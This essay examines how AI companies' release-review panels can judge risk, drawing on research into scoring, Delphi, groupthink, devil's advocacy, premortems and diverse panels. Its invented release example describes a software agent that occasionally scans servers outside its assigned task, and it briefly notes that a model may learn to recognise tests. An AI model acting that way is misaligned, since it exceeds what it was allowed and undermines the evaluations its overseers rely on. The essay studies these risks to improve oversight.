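|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays within its task (make-or-break) | 7 | 3, 6, 6, 7, 7 | 4 |
| Safeguards stop criminal use (make-or-break) | 7 | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8 | 7 |
| Attackers gain little they don't already have | 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4 |
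| The tests would have revealed serious faults | 6 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 | 5 |
| The company can spot misuse and cut off access | 8 | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 8 |
| Businesses benefit from the release | 9 | 7, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 9 |

The reviewer who gave the first topic a 3 has read in the appendix that, in two of 400 trials, the agent scanned a server nobody had asked it to touch. When she tells the others, who had missed this, the median score falls from 6 to 4. In an ordinary meeting, she might have kept quiet after hearing four colleagues call the agent well behaved.

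The reviewers' scores for the tests range from 2 to 8, so the chair knows to spend time there. The two most confident reviewers were counting an extra week of testing that hasn't happened yet.

The six final medians average a mildly favorable 6.2, but the final discussion is about the two 4s, because a 9 for business benefits can't make up for an agent that gets into a hospital's network. A reviewer suggests locking the agent inside each customer's own systems. That would keep it out of other networks but wouldn't stop it from helping attackers. Most of the panel can accept the remaining risk because the safeguards and the monitoring both scored well. The panel votes four to one to release the agent to 50 vetted customers once staff have repeated the trials with the lock in place. The minutes record all the scores, including the dissenter's.

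The board might have reached the same decision through free discussion, and the example only illustrates how the method is meant to work. One weakness of the method is that asking a board to accept or amend a proposed rating invites anchoring, especially when the staff who propose it also built the model. In the example, every member except the reviewer who had read the appendix scored the first topic close to the staff's 7. A company could easily avoid this by hiding the staff's ratings until the reviewers have recorded their own.

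### Estimating in rounds

In the example, the reviewers estimate, talk, and estimate again. Researchers have been testing versions of this sequence for decades, mostly with numerical questions.

The oldest version of structured scoring is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, designed in the 1950s. Panel members answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends them a summary of the answers, and they can revise their own. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average or the median. Because the answers are anonymous, members don't have to contradict their boss openly and can change their minds without losing face.

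The information a facilitator circulates affects whether panelists' revisions improve their forecasts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe an experiment in which some panels saw other members' reasons, some saw only averages, and some saw neither. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts least, but the changes they made tended to improve accuracy. Those who saw averages changed more without becoming more accurate. An AI company that circulated only the panel's median risk estimate would probably increase agreement more than accuracy. Rowe and Wright recommend panels of five to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge, and tentatively advise collecting reasons from all of them.

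In the nominal group technique, members estimate alone, discuss the question face to face, and then estimate alone again. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is similar but asks for more detail. Each expert first studies the question privately and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. A facilitator shows the group the anonymous answers. The experts discuss the evidence and check that they all understand the question the same way, then revise their answers privately, and the facilitator averages them. Checking the wording would be useful in deployment review, where one reviewer might take "serious incident" to mean a death and another might take it to mean a day of bad press.

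The evidence that such methods beat an ordinary meeting is favourable but limited. Rowe and Wright counted five studies in which Delphi was more accurate, one in which the meeting was more accurate, and one tie. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), reported the same counts but with two ties, and found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Graefe and Armstrong's *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) excluded two of the studies for not measuring the accuracy of numerical estimates, which left three in favour of Delphi and one against. Many Delphi experiments also used students, who answered questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Rowe and Wright think this may make the method look less useful than it is, because people who know nothing about a subject have little knowledge to share.

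Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own comparison, randomly assigning 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups held ordinary meetings, 11 used Delphi, 11 used the nominal group technique, and 11 traded in a prediction market, where people in effect bet on the answer. Each group estimated ten percentages that had correct answers. The researchers had asked eight specialists to predict the results, and none expected ordinary meetings to beat any other method.

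Overall, Delphi, nominal groups, markets and meetings did not differ significantly in accuracy. Delphi was more accurate than the meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight. The nominal groups had mixed results, and the markets did worse than the meetings on three questions. All three structured methods improved on individuals' earlier estimates, but only Delphi clearly beat a simple average of those estimates.

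The conditions of this experiment probably favored ordinary meetings. The students had no boss in the room, no career at stake, and little specialist knowledge to hide or share. A committee that includes the head of research faces more pressure to conform. Eleven groups per method is also too few to detect a modest difference. Still, the study is a reason not to expect much from changing the format of a meeting alone. It also suggests a simple first step for AI companies: collect every reviewer's estimate before the discussion and record the average.

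### Measuring disagreement

Advocates of scoring would ask a company that trusts its free discussions to run a noise audit, which measures how much its reviewers disagree. In *Noise* (2016), Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe two audits they ran at financial firms. Managers wrote several realistic case files. On a single day, about 70 professionals at one firm and about 50 at the other each took half a day to put a dollar value on two to four cases. They did not know the study was about consistency.

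The researchers calculated a noise index for every pair of employees by dividing the difference between their two valuations by the average of the two. Valuations of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by $400 and average $800, so the index is 50%. Executives expected an index of 5% to 10%, but it averaged 48% at the first firm and 60% at the second. Among people with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%, so experience had done almost nothing to reduce disagreement.

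The insurance audit mentioned earlier, which found a 55% gap between underwriters, also covered the employees who decide how much to pay out on claims. They differed by 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much expert judgements vary, the median answer was 10%.

The average noise index is 71% for the five reviewers in the earlier example, whose risk estimates ran from 2% to 10%. However, the index is a poor measure for small probabilities. Estimates of 2% and 10% give an index of 133%, while estimates of 82% and 90%, which are also 8 points apart, give 9%. For deployment review, it would be more informative to report the gap in points and count how often two reviewers would have made different decisions.

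Reducing the noise takes continuing work. McAuley (2022), in *Towards More Consistent Decision Making*, gives the example of IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad. Its examiners follow detailed marking criteria and retrain regularly, and a second examiner re-marks a random sample of papers. An AI company makes too few release decisions to copy all of this, but its reviewers could practise on old release files and compare scores.

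### Formulas and experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a more radical argument in 1954. He distinguished between collecting information and combining it. An experienced clinician may be very good at noticing that a patient is evasive, but must then weigh this against test scores and medical history. People weigh the same facts differently from day to day, while a formula always weighs them the same way. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found hardly any in which the clinicians predicted better than a simple statistical rule. He accepted that a formula should sometimes be overruled, for example when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but the man has just broken his leg.

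Later research mostly supports him. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour in 2000 and found that mechanical prediction, by formula or statistical rule, was about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgement. Depending on the analysis, the formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%, with the two about equal in the rest. Kahneman and his 2016 co-authors slightly overstate the algorithms' record when they write that algorithms won about half of several hundred comparisons and roughly tied the others, because they leave out the minority that the experts won.

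Diagnostic rules in medicine have a weaker record. In the few studies that compare them with doctors' own judgement, the rules are rarely superior. A rule that misses fewer sick patients usually also clears fewer patients, so it may just be more cautious than the doctors, not better at telling who is ill.

Most formulas need hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, which no AI company has for severe harm. Kahneman and colleagues propose a "reasoned rule" that doesn't need them. The company picks six to eight variables that are undeniably related to the outcome, puts them on a common scale and weights them equally. In many fields, such rules have been about as accurate as statistical models built from outcome data. But the economist Jason Collins objects that such a rule "cannot avoid the question" of what the right answer is (Collins, in *Noise*). Everyone agrees that debt makes a borrower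 more likely to default, but it is less clear whether a model that refuses more requests in testing is less dangerous in use, since it may have learned to recognise the tests.

Grove's findings compare a formula's final answer with an expert's, so they also support something stricter than the protocol, which leaves the final answer to the experts. The 1956 interviews are closer to what the protocol recommends, but they were used only to select recruits for one army. A company could draw on both by calculating a simple average of the scores and requiring the panel to explain in writing any decision that departs from it. In the invented release, the explanation would be one sentence about the hospital's network.

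### Structured interviews

Job interviews are the closest well-studied analogue of the protocol. In a structured interview, the interviewer asks job-related questions, rates each trait on a fixed scale based on the answers, and forms an overall opinion at the end. Researchers measure success by the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance, where 0 means the ratings don't predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

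*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that earlier researchers had overstated many of these correlations. Employers can observe job performance only among people they hired, who tend to be more alike than the applicants were. This similarity lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upwards. However, they had been taking large adjustments from one type of study and applying them to another type that needed little or none. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the corrected figures.

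| | Older estimate | Corrected estimate | Spread between settings (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

The correction lowered both figures but widened the gap between them, and structured interviews ranked as the best single predictor of job performance. If ratings and performance both follow bell curves, an interviewer comparing two random applicants will rate the better one higher about 64% of the time with a correlation of 0.42, and about 56% of the time with a correlation of 0.19. A coin toss would pick the better one 50% of the time.

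Research on structured interviews is the best evidence for structured scoring because it comes from real decisions with consequences. Still, structured interviews get many comparisons between candidates wrong, and their accuracy varies widely. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, the correlation between interview scores and job performance is below 0.18, which is no better than for an average unstructured interview. Structured interviewers also ask every candidate the same, better questions, so some of the advantage may come from the questions rather than from separate scores or delayed judgement. The equivalent for an AI company would be running the same well-designed tests on every model, which several companies already try to do.

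### Consistent scores can be consistently wrong

No one appears to have published a controlled test of the full Mediating Assessments Protocol. The closest evidence is the venture capital firm's experience. Members of the firm told the protocol's developers that it saved time and had led to distinctly better decisions on several investments. These are the impressions of people who chose the method, and the developers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review says that "Quantitative effects will take years to assess." The case for the protocol therefore rests on evidence for its parts, which might work less well together or in a different kind of decision.

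Interviewers, clinicians and loan officers make the same kind of judgement many times, and somebody eventually finds out who performed well, recovered or defaulted. Researchers can then work out which traits are worth scoring. Deployment review is different because no company has seen enough severe AI disasters to learn which of the six rows in the invented score sheet predict them, or whether a seventh row would predict them better.

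Because squared error is the sum of squared bias and noise, a score sheet can make reviewers more consistent but less accurate. The five reviewers in the earlier example had a bias of −4 points and a noise term of 8, for a squared error of 24. If a score sheet halves the noise to 4 and leaves the bias unchanged, the error falls to 20. But if the sheet omits a danger and each reviewer's estimate drops by another point as a result, the bias becomes −5 and the error rises to 29. Even a half-point drop would cancel the benefit. Reviewers would probably also trust the worse estimates more, because those estimates are closer together.

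Choosing the rows of the scoring sheet is therefore at least as important as scoring them, and it gives power to whoever does it. Executives who want to launch could leave out an awkward topic months before the meeting, when nobody is paying attention. Product teams will also learn what the sheet covers and concentrate on that. Reviewers could guard against both problems by adding a blank row, where each of them must name and score the most serious danger the sheet omits. Defenders of experienced judgement doubt that any form can keep up with new models, and they are partly right, since the blank row relies on reviewers' own judgement to find what the form misses.

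A company can also give its reviewers some of the feedback that interviewers get. It could have them estimate things they can soon check, such as whether outside testers will defeat the safeguards within 30 days, or whether the agent will leave its assigned task during the first 10,000 hours of use. After 40 or 50 such questions, the company would have a rough idea of whose estimates to trust and which rows of the sheet were useful. It would still have to assume that people who are good at predicting small failures are also good at predicting catastrophic ones.

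## The case for organised disagreement

A score sheet records only the doubts reviewers are willing to write down. In the invented release, the panel lowered a score because one reviewer told the others about two worrying trials she had found in an appendix. Advocates of organised disagreement think people in her position often say nothing, and that this is the main reason review bodies fail. They want companies to assign someone to object, so that objecting takes less courage.

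A story in *Performing a Project Premortem*, by the psychologist Gary Klein (2007), supports bias-countering procedures. A team was building software for military planners of air campaigns, and one member had sat silently through a long opening meeting. When the leader asked everyone to imagine that the project had failed and explain why, he pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had already written a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it before the leader asked.

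How much candour helps depends on whether anyone has a doubt to voice. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of noticing a serious flaw, and those who notice it speak up 30% of the time. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them raises the flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.3)⁵ ≈ 38%

Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw in a model. If those who notice it speak up 30% of the time, the chance that at least one reviewer raises it is 38%. If they speak up 90% of the time, the chance is 79%. But if each reviewer has only a 5% chance of noticing the flaw, the same gain in candour raises the chance from 7% to just 21%. Candid reviewers will also voice more unfounded doubts about safe models, so a longer list of objections doesn't guarantee a better decision.

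### Groupthink

The best-known theory of why doubts go unspoken is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis introduced in 1971. He argued that members of a close-knit group under stress can come to value agreement more than a realistic look at their options. He drew the idea from American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, and contrasted them with two decisions he considered sound, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

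In the full theory, seven conditions push a group towards agreement, including cohesion, stress, isolation from outsiders, a leader who promotes a favoured option, and the lack of a methodical procedure. The group then shows symptoms such as self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, and "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the others. As a result, it considers few alternatives and makes no plans for failure.

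The British magazine The Psychologist notes that Janis relied on case studies and did not write about experiments. He also knew how each case had ended, which may have made the decision-makers' reasoning look worse to him, as it did to Baron and Hershey's students.

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the later research, including 11 laboratory studies. Janis had considered cohesion the most important condition for groupthink, but the evidence was weak. Of seven experiments on cohesion, two found no effect, one found an effect in the wrong direction, and four gave weak or mixed support. An analysis of ten historical cases also found only a weak link between cohesion and the pursuit of agreement. A review body is therefore not obviously at risk of groupthink just because its members like one another.

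The evidence against domineering leaders was better. In two experiments, researchers gave each group member some facts that the others lacked, and groups mentioned fewer facts when the leader was directive or had a strong need for power. In another experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's, although their members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. Advocates of organised disagreement worry about this pattern. A simple precaution is for the chair of a review body to speak last.

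Methodical procedures also had some support. The jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms, and the researchers who studied it credited its methodical approach. However, one jury is weak evidence, and the laboratory results on procedures were mixed.

Esser concluded that it was too early to say whether groupthink theory as a whole was valid. Thirteen years later, in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) still found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables. Companies can use the findings about leaders without accepting the rest of the theory.

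The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalysed Janis's cases and found that unspoken doubts explained only some of them. In two of the six decisions he counted as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, advisers publicly went along with plans they did not privately accept. In the other four, including Watergate and Pearl Harbor, the members had come to believe in the plan. Making it safer to speak might have helped Kennedy's advisers, but a group that believes in its plan has few doubts to voice, so it needs someone to create them.

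### Devil's advocates and opposing teams

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured option, regardless of personal belief. In a deployment review, the chair would appoint one before the meeting and allow time to read the whole file. After the staff recommended release and before the vote, the advocate would attack the weakest assumptions behind the recommendation. The staff would then defend the proposal or change it.

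In dialectical inquiry, one team writes down the assumptions behind its recommendation, and a second team builds a rival recommendation on plausible opposite assumptions. The teams debate until they agree on which assumptions to keep, then write a joint recommendation. For instance, if the first team assumes that the company will notice misuse of its software agent within an hour, the second might assume that it will take a week and propose a much smaller release. The management scholar Richard Cosier identified the stated alternative as the fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, since a devil's advocate can criticise a plan without having a better one.

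In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups work on a complicated business problem using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members discuss the problem and look for a solution everyone can accept. Groups that used either of the first two methods produced better recommendations, and relied on better assumptions, than the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily.

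Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, used new data to explain the difference. Groups using either form of organised conflict made recommendations that were significantly better than the average of their members' own, while consensus groups did not. Beating the average member is a low bar, but it is useful for a company to check whether its review meetings clear it, because a meeting that can't is mostly a waste of time.

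Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry left their firms in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus. Its users were also the most satisfied, contrary to earlier experiments. An AI company might still start with a devil's advocate, because one critic is easier to find than a second team.

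The management scholar Charles Schwenk pooled the research on devil's advocacy in 1990. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not. This result supports giving a decision maker a critique to read, but it is weaker evidence of how a committee will argue.

Many of these experiments used the expert approach as their comparison, which *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* describes as decision makers working from analyses and proposals by staff experts. This comparison is relevant because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works in much the same way when it receives a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The task is less relevant, because participants mostly had to devise a strategy for a company, and a good critic can improve a strategy without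 deciding whether anyone should carry it out. The results are therefore better evidence that criticism would improve the conditions of a release than that it would help reviewers tell safe models from unsafe ones.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth objects that a devil's advocate is only acting. She thinks authentic dissent, which comes from someone who really holds the minority view, affects listeners differently. An experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) tested this by keeping the arguments the same. Each participant considered a compensation case and read scripted arguments that seemed to come from three other people. Two agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, some participants believed the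 dissent was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) summarises earlier work in which a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. For a review body, that would be worse than no effect, because members would leave with new arguments for a launch they already favoured.

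The 2001 experiment measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. It included three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Authentic dissenters did better than all three. The last comparison is surprising, because that advocate actually held the position she argued. It suggests that a chair who finds a sincere doubter should ask her to speak for herself rather than appoint her devil's advocate.

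Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that one sincere challenger can free others to disagree with the majority, even when the challenger is wrong. This helps a panel with several silent doubters, but less obviously one whose majority is right.

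*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option before they met, while in others one member had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking mainly information that supported their favourite option, partly because of its effect on their confidence. A review body that agrees from the start may therefore request the wrong tests or no tests at all.

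Looking at both sides of the evidence should lead to a better decision, but it isn't the same as making one. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and a larger team later examined decision quality directly, using problems that groups could solve only by pooling what each member knew.

These findings are compatible with the business experiments. A group can do better with a devil's advocate than with a search for consensus, and better still with a member who sincerely disagrees. Nobody can order a colleague to have a sincere doubt, but a chair can find existing doubts by asking every member for a private estimate before the meeting, then inviting whoever is most worried to speak early. If nobody is worried, an assigned critic is the best substitute available inside the panel.

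### The premortem

In Klein's premortem, everyone on the team spends a few minutes criticising the plan. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those that would normally be impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until the group has a full list. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

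The leader might ask reviewers to imagine that, six months after launch, the software agent has shut down a hospital's network. One reviewer might write that a technician gave the agent an administrator's password to save time, and another that the alarm went off on a Sunday when nobody was on duty. Because the leader has asked them to explain a failure, neither reviewer has to accuse a colleague of having a bad plan.

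The consultants Koller and Lovallo recommend holding a premortem after the decision to proceed, because they see it as a way to reduce risks, not to reopen the decision. They would not let the chief executive or the project's champion run it. In a deployment review, a premortem held after the decision is too late to prevent a false approval. A panel could hold it after reading the file and before scoring it, although people who want the launch would then have a reason to keep their best objections to themselves.

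A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might occur. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. Klein misreports this result when he writes, in support of the method, that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A reviewer who lists 13 ways for a launch to fail instead of ten has helped only if at least one of the extra three matters.

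Gallop, Willy and Bischoff's 2016 experiment is better evidence that premortems produce useful objections. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Senior faculty members then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. Collins reports that the premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. That is close to what a review body needs. But all the teams examined the same flawed plan, so the experiment could not show how many false alarms they would raise about a sound one.

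Engineers at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear complex, also believe that premortems help them find risks. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years and judged them favourably. The review benefits from covering real projects, but a site's review of its own practice is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. Doing a premortem, in which students imagined that the plan had failed, reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A review body that holds a premortem and immediately discusses remedies might therefore regain some of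 its confidence before anyone has tested the remedies.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, the effect on confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in a group. The sample is too small to rule out a difference, but the result gives companies little reason to insist on a meeting. Reviewers could write their lists alone, so that nobody sees who is worried.

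Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so the researchers could not tell whether a premortem reduces confidence more in bad plans than in good ones. If it reduces confidence equally in both, it has the same effect as telling panel A to be stricter. A company could test this by planting a serious flaw in ten of 20 old release files and comparing how many flawed and sound files its reviewers stop with and without a premortem.

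The evidence on what people do after a premortem is mixed. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made people less confident but more likely to blame an imagined failure on causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who did premortems did no more to improve their results than those in the other conditions. A reviewer at an AI company might similarly blame an imagined disaster on an unusually clever criminal and never ask why the monitoring missed him. But the participants were individuals working on personal tasks, so a team with a shared plan might behave differently.

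In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had 52 Army cadets work in teams on six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military method for evaluating plans. According to *Premortem light*, which covers similar exercises at the same university, teams that used a short premortem made better plans and fewer errors, were less likely to fixate on one idea, and took no longer overall. These teams carried out their own plans and soon saw the results, so the exercises offer some of the most direct evidence that a premortem can improve performance. However, a field exercise lasts only minutes, so the cadets had not become invested in a plan over many months.

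### Red teams that attack the argument

Red teams at AI companies usually try to make a model misbehave, but they can also attack the case for approving it. Two or three people from outside the product team would start work when the staff finish their draft, perhaps two weeks before the review. They would list everything that must be true for the release to be safe and look for the claim most likely to be false. The panel would receive their report with the staff's reply.

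In the invented release, the staff might write that the agent "almost never" leaves its assigned task, because it did so in only two of 400 trials. The red team could ask how often customers will use the agent. If they run 10,000 tasks a month, two in 400 means about 50 departures a month. With so few trials, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 180. The red team has given the panel a number to discuss in place of a comforting phrase, though it hasn't discovered a new fault.

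A red team of this kind has more time than a devil's advocate and can run its own tests, so it can find problems that nobody on the panel has noticed. This matters most when the panel is made up of sincere believers. OpenAI's critics of training runs do similar work on safety cases. The experiments on devil's advocacy and premortems did not test whether two weeks of hostile reading leads to better approvals, so the case for such a red team rests on the plausible idea that people find more errors when they have time to look and nothing to gain by missing them.

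A red team can be biased too. If the company praises it for every flaw it finds, its members will learn to report trivial ones, and the panel will have to separate these from the serious ones. The company could ask the team to rank its objections and say which, if any, should stop the release.

### Can the majority ignore its critics?

Sceptics of organised disagreement think companies will turn it into a ritual. Everyone knows the devil's advocate has to object, so the other reviewers can listen politely and vote as they planned. The company can then claim it considered the other side. Nemeth's work suggests that the exercise may even harden the majority's opinion.

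Defenders reply that companies can give critics more power than just a chance to speak. The executives who want the launch would not decide the critic's pay or promotion, and the role would rotate. Before the vote, the staff would have to answer each serious objection in writing by accepting it, explaining why it is wrong, or describing a test that would settle it.

Rotating the role of critic and requiring a written answer to each objection is a better design than a lone advocate in a meeting. Rotation keeps colleagues from seeing one critic as the person who always says no, and many of them will have to do the job one day. A new critic may not know where the weak points in a safety file usually are, so a term of several reviews is probably better than one. A written answer makes an objection harder to ignore and lets someone check a year later which objections were right.

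The written answer doesn't make an insincere critic sincere, though, and none of the experiments above tested protected critics who could demand one. Staff could also become very good at writing answers. The panel should therefore record its risk estimates before and after it reads the exchange. If objections never change the estimates in 30 reviews, either the critics are weak or the panel is ignoring them.

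Written records can also discourage frankness. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, held them quietly in a trusted group and kept no written record, partly because a leak could undermine support for the strategy. They also warn that participants can use a premortem to weaken a plan or delay the process in a futile effort to remove every risk. An AI company faces the same dangers. An employee's vivid account of a future disaster would reflect badly on it in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The company could record the objections and answers without naming who raised each objection.

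Even a named objection with a written answer may not change the outcome. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers opposed the launch and managers overruled them.

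## The case for mixed membership

A critic who has worked with the other reviewers for years will probably overlook much of what they overlook. Supporters of mixed membership would therefore change who sits on the panel as well as how its members talk to each other. They argue that people with different knowledge make different mistakes, so a mixed panel can catch a flaw that six similar experts would all miss.

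### Four meanings of diversity

Demographic diversity concerns traits such as age, sex, race and nationality. Professional diversity concerns training and work experience, so a panel might include a virologist, a security engineer and a lawyer. Cognitive diversity means different ways of reasoning. One reviewer might begin with the record of similar launches, while another traces how an attack would unfold. A member is independent if the company cannot reward or punish her, financially or in her career, for her opinion.

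A panel can easily have one of demographic diversity, professional diversity, independence and varied ways of reasoning without the others. Three women and three men from five countries are demographically diverse, but if all six are machine-learning engineers who own stock in the company, they may have most of the same blind spots. Replacing one of them with a retired air-accident investigator who owns no stock would add professional diversity, independence and probably an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

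Much of the theory is about differences in how people reason. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, call this "functional diversity" and distinguish it from "identity diversity", which for them includes training as well as demographic traits. They think people's backgrounds may well shape how they solve problems, but warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust. *Landscapes and bandits* (2023) notes that theorists also tend to use different models for the two. Evidence about one kind of diversity is therefore weak support for claims about the other.

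### The diversity prediction theorem

Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, gives the simplest argument for a mixed panel. If a group averages its members' estimates, then

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Page calls the last term "prediction diversity". Suppose a deployment carries a 10% risk of a serious incident and three reviewers estimate the risk at 3%, 6% and 9%. Their errors are 7, 4 and 1 points, so their mean squared error is 22. Their estimates lie 3, 0 and 3 points from their average of 6%, so the variance is 6. The theorem gives the squared error of the average as 22 − 6 = 16, which is correct because the average is 4 points too low.

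The table shows what happens if the company replaces the reviewer who said 9%.

| Estimates (true risk 10%) | Average | Members' average squared error | Prediction diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 16 |
| 3, 6, 15 | 8 | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| 3, 6, 45 | 18 | 430 | 366 | 64 |

The reviewer who says 15% is a worse judge than the one she replaces, but she makes the panel better because she errs in the opposite direction from her colleagues. Page's example is the 2005 American football draft, in which teams take turns choosing new players. Seven forecasters predicted when 12 players would be chosen. Their average squared error was 137.3 and their diversity was 102.9, so their combined forecast had an error of 34.4. The best individual forecaster had an error of 75.

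Page concludes that diversity matters "just as much as individual ability". The two terms have equal weight in the equation, but a company can't raise one without affecting the other. The reviewer who says 45% adds a lot of diversity but makes the panel much worse. A panel improves when it adds a member who is reasonably accurate and whose mistakes offset the others', but the company usually can't tell in advance who that is.

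The theorem is also Kahneman's error equation rearranged, so Page's diversity and Kahneman's noise are the same number in this calculation. They disagree about whether it is useful because they have different decisions in mind. Scatter among reviewers is harmful when one reviewer decides, since the outcome then depends on who that reviewer is. It does no harm when somebody averages the estimates. A company that appoints a varied panel but lets the chair decide alone may get the noise without the benefit, unless the chair takes the other members' estimates into account.

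### Correlated errors

Adding members is a poor substitute for adding different ones. Suppose that each reviewer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of *s* points, that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of *r*, and that the panel has *n* members. The variance of the panel's average is

s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

This is the same arithmetic that applied to one reviewer scoring several topics. If *s* is 10 points and *r* is 0.5, six reviewers have a typical error of 7.6 points. Doubling the panel to twelve only reduces that to 7.4, and even a thousand reviewers would have a typical error of about 7.1, because the part of the error they share never averages out. If the company instead chooses six reviewers whose errors correlate at only 0.2, the typical error falls to 5.8.

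Six reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones, and six with a correlation of 0.2 are worth three.

Nobody outside the companies knows what *r* is for their reviewers, but it is probably high when members have the same training, use the same tests and talk to each other every day. A company that had its reviewers practise on short-term predictions could also use the results to measure how often members were wrong on the same ones.

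Choosing outsiders does not guarantee a low correlation between members' errors, because all members rely on the same file. If the staff's report leaves out a failed test, a virologist from a university and an engineer from the product team will both be too confident. Outside members therefore need access to the raw results and, ideally, the right to order their own tests.

### Does diversity beat ability?

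Page and his co-author Lu Hong have made the bolder claim that a team chosen at random can beat a team of the best individuals. Many people cite this finding in favour of mixed groups.

Their evidence came partly from a computer simulation that arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver had three numbers. A solver with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 checked one place ahead, then four, then 11, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three steps led to one. In a team, the solvers took turns, each starting where the previous one had stopped.

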